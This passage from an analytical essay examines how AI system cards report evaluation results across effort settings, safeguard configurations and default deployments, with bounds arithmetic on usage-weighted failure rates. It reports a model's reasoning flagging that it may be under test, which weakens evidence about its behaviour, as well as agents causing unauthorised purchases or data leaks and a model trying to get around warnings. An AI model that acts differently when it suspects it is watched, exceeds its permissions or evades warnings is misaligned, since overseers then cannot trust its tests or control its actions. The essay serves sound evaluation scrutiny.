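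Maximum effort can also make such tests harder to interpret. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at max. Part of the increase may come from longer reasoning, which gives the model more room to mention a suspicion it would have had anyway. But if Astra does recognise more tests at max, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would act with a real user. Appendix 3.2 requires providers to minimise both under-elicitation and deception during evaluations, and raising the effort setting could reduce under-elicitation but make deception worse.

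The choice of mode made little difference on ExploitBench, a cyber test that uses known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort tested. If it does as well at higher settings, every usage-weighted average will also be 100%. However, the score combines five attempts at each flaw, so someone who makes a single attempt might do considerably worse. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training.

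Developers can use extra computation to get biology results without naming an effort setting. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reports using one answer per question on three tests and a consensus of 32 answers on the fourth, which covers practical laboratory knowledge. Sol scored 79.2% on that fourth test, just below the 80% threshold. A user who asks once doesn't get a consensus of 32, so the score is a best-effort result that the evaluator arranged, whatever the effort setting was.

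### Reporting what users get by default

OpenAI does say which configuration users get by default in one set of results. It measured how often models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions. It ran the models with and without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, and labels the version with the policy as the default for users.

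| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy (default) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Luna has the worst result without the policy, but Sol does with it. Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's in the first column and 2.7 times in the second. The two columns show readers how the models behave without this protection and in the set-up people normally get. OpenAI could report effort settings the same way, with one column for the default and another for the maximum. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so even the default column doesn't estimate how often things go wrong in real offices.

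Labels also have to be accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally listed max as the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected the level to high. Anyone who relied on the first version would have been misled about which setting to choose. OpenAI similarly revised the health scores in Astra's card 19 days after publication because of a misconfiguration.

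Evaluation results should identify the model's safeguards as well as its effort setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A result reported only for "the model at max" would therefore be ambiguous, because it could refer to either configuration.

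OpenAI has since published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The contents page separates the tests used to assess capability thresholds from "additional informational assessments". That should make it easier to see which results informed a threshold decision, and so where a weak test would matter most.

### Can a reader reconstruct either result?

Readers can reconstruct a best-effort result for some risks from the text of the Astra card. The expert-led cyberattacks are the clearest case, because OpenAI gives the effort level, the number of subagents and the time taken. The card includes a maximum-effort result for obeying restrictions, but readers would need results at other settings to know whether maximum effort is the worst case. They can't tell from the text whether the model ran at its strongest setting for biology.

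A usage-weighted result is out of reach, because OpenAI doesn't publish each mode's share of use and most of the written results cover only one setting or don't name it. Some arithmetic shows how little a single setting reveals. If a mode gives a share w of all outputs and fails at rate h, and nothing is known about the other modes, the average failure rate R can lie anywhere in this range:

w × h ≤ R ≤ w × h + (1 − w)

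Suppose 2% of Astra's outputs came from maximum effort, where it tried to get around warnings 19% of the time. Its average rate across all outputs could be anywhere from 0.4% to 98.4%. If OpenAI also published a rate of 10% at the lowest setting, and every other setting fell between the two, the range would shrink to between 10% and 19% without any usage figures. Narrowing it further would require the share of outputs from each setting.

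Even with results for every mode and each mode's exact share of use, the average would measure performance on OpenAI's test prompts, many of which are deliberately difficult, rather than on customers' ordinary requests.
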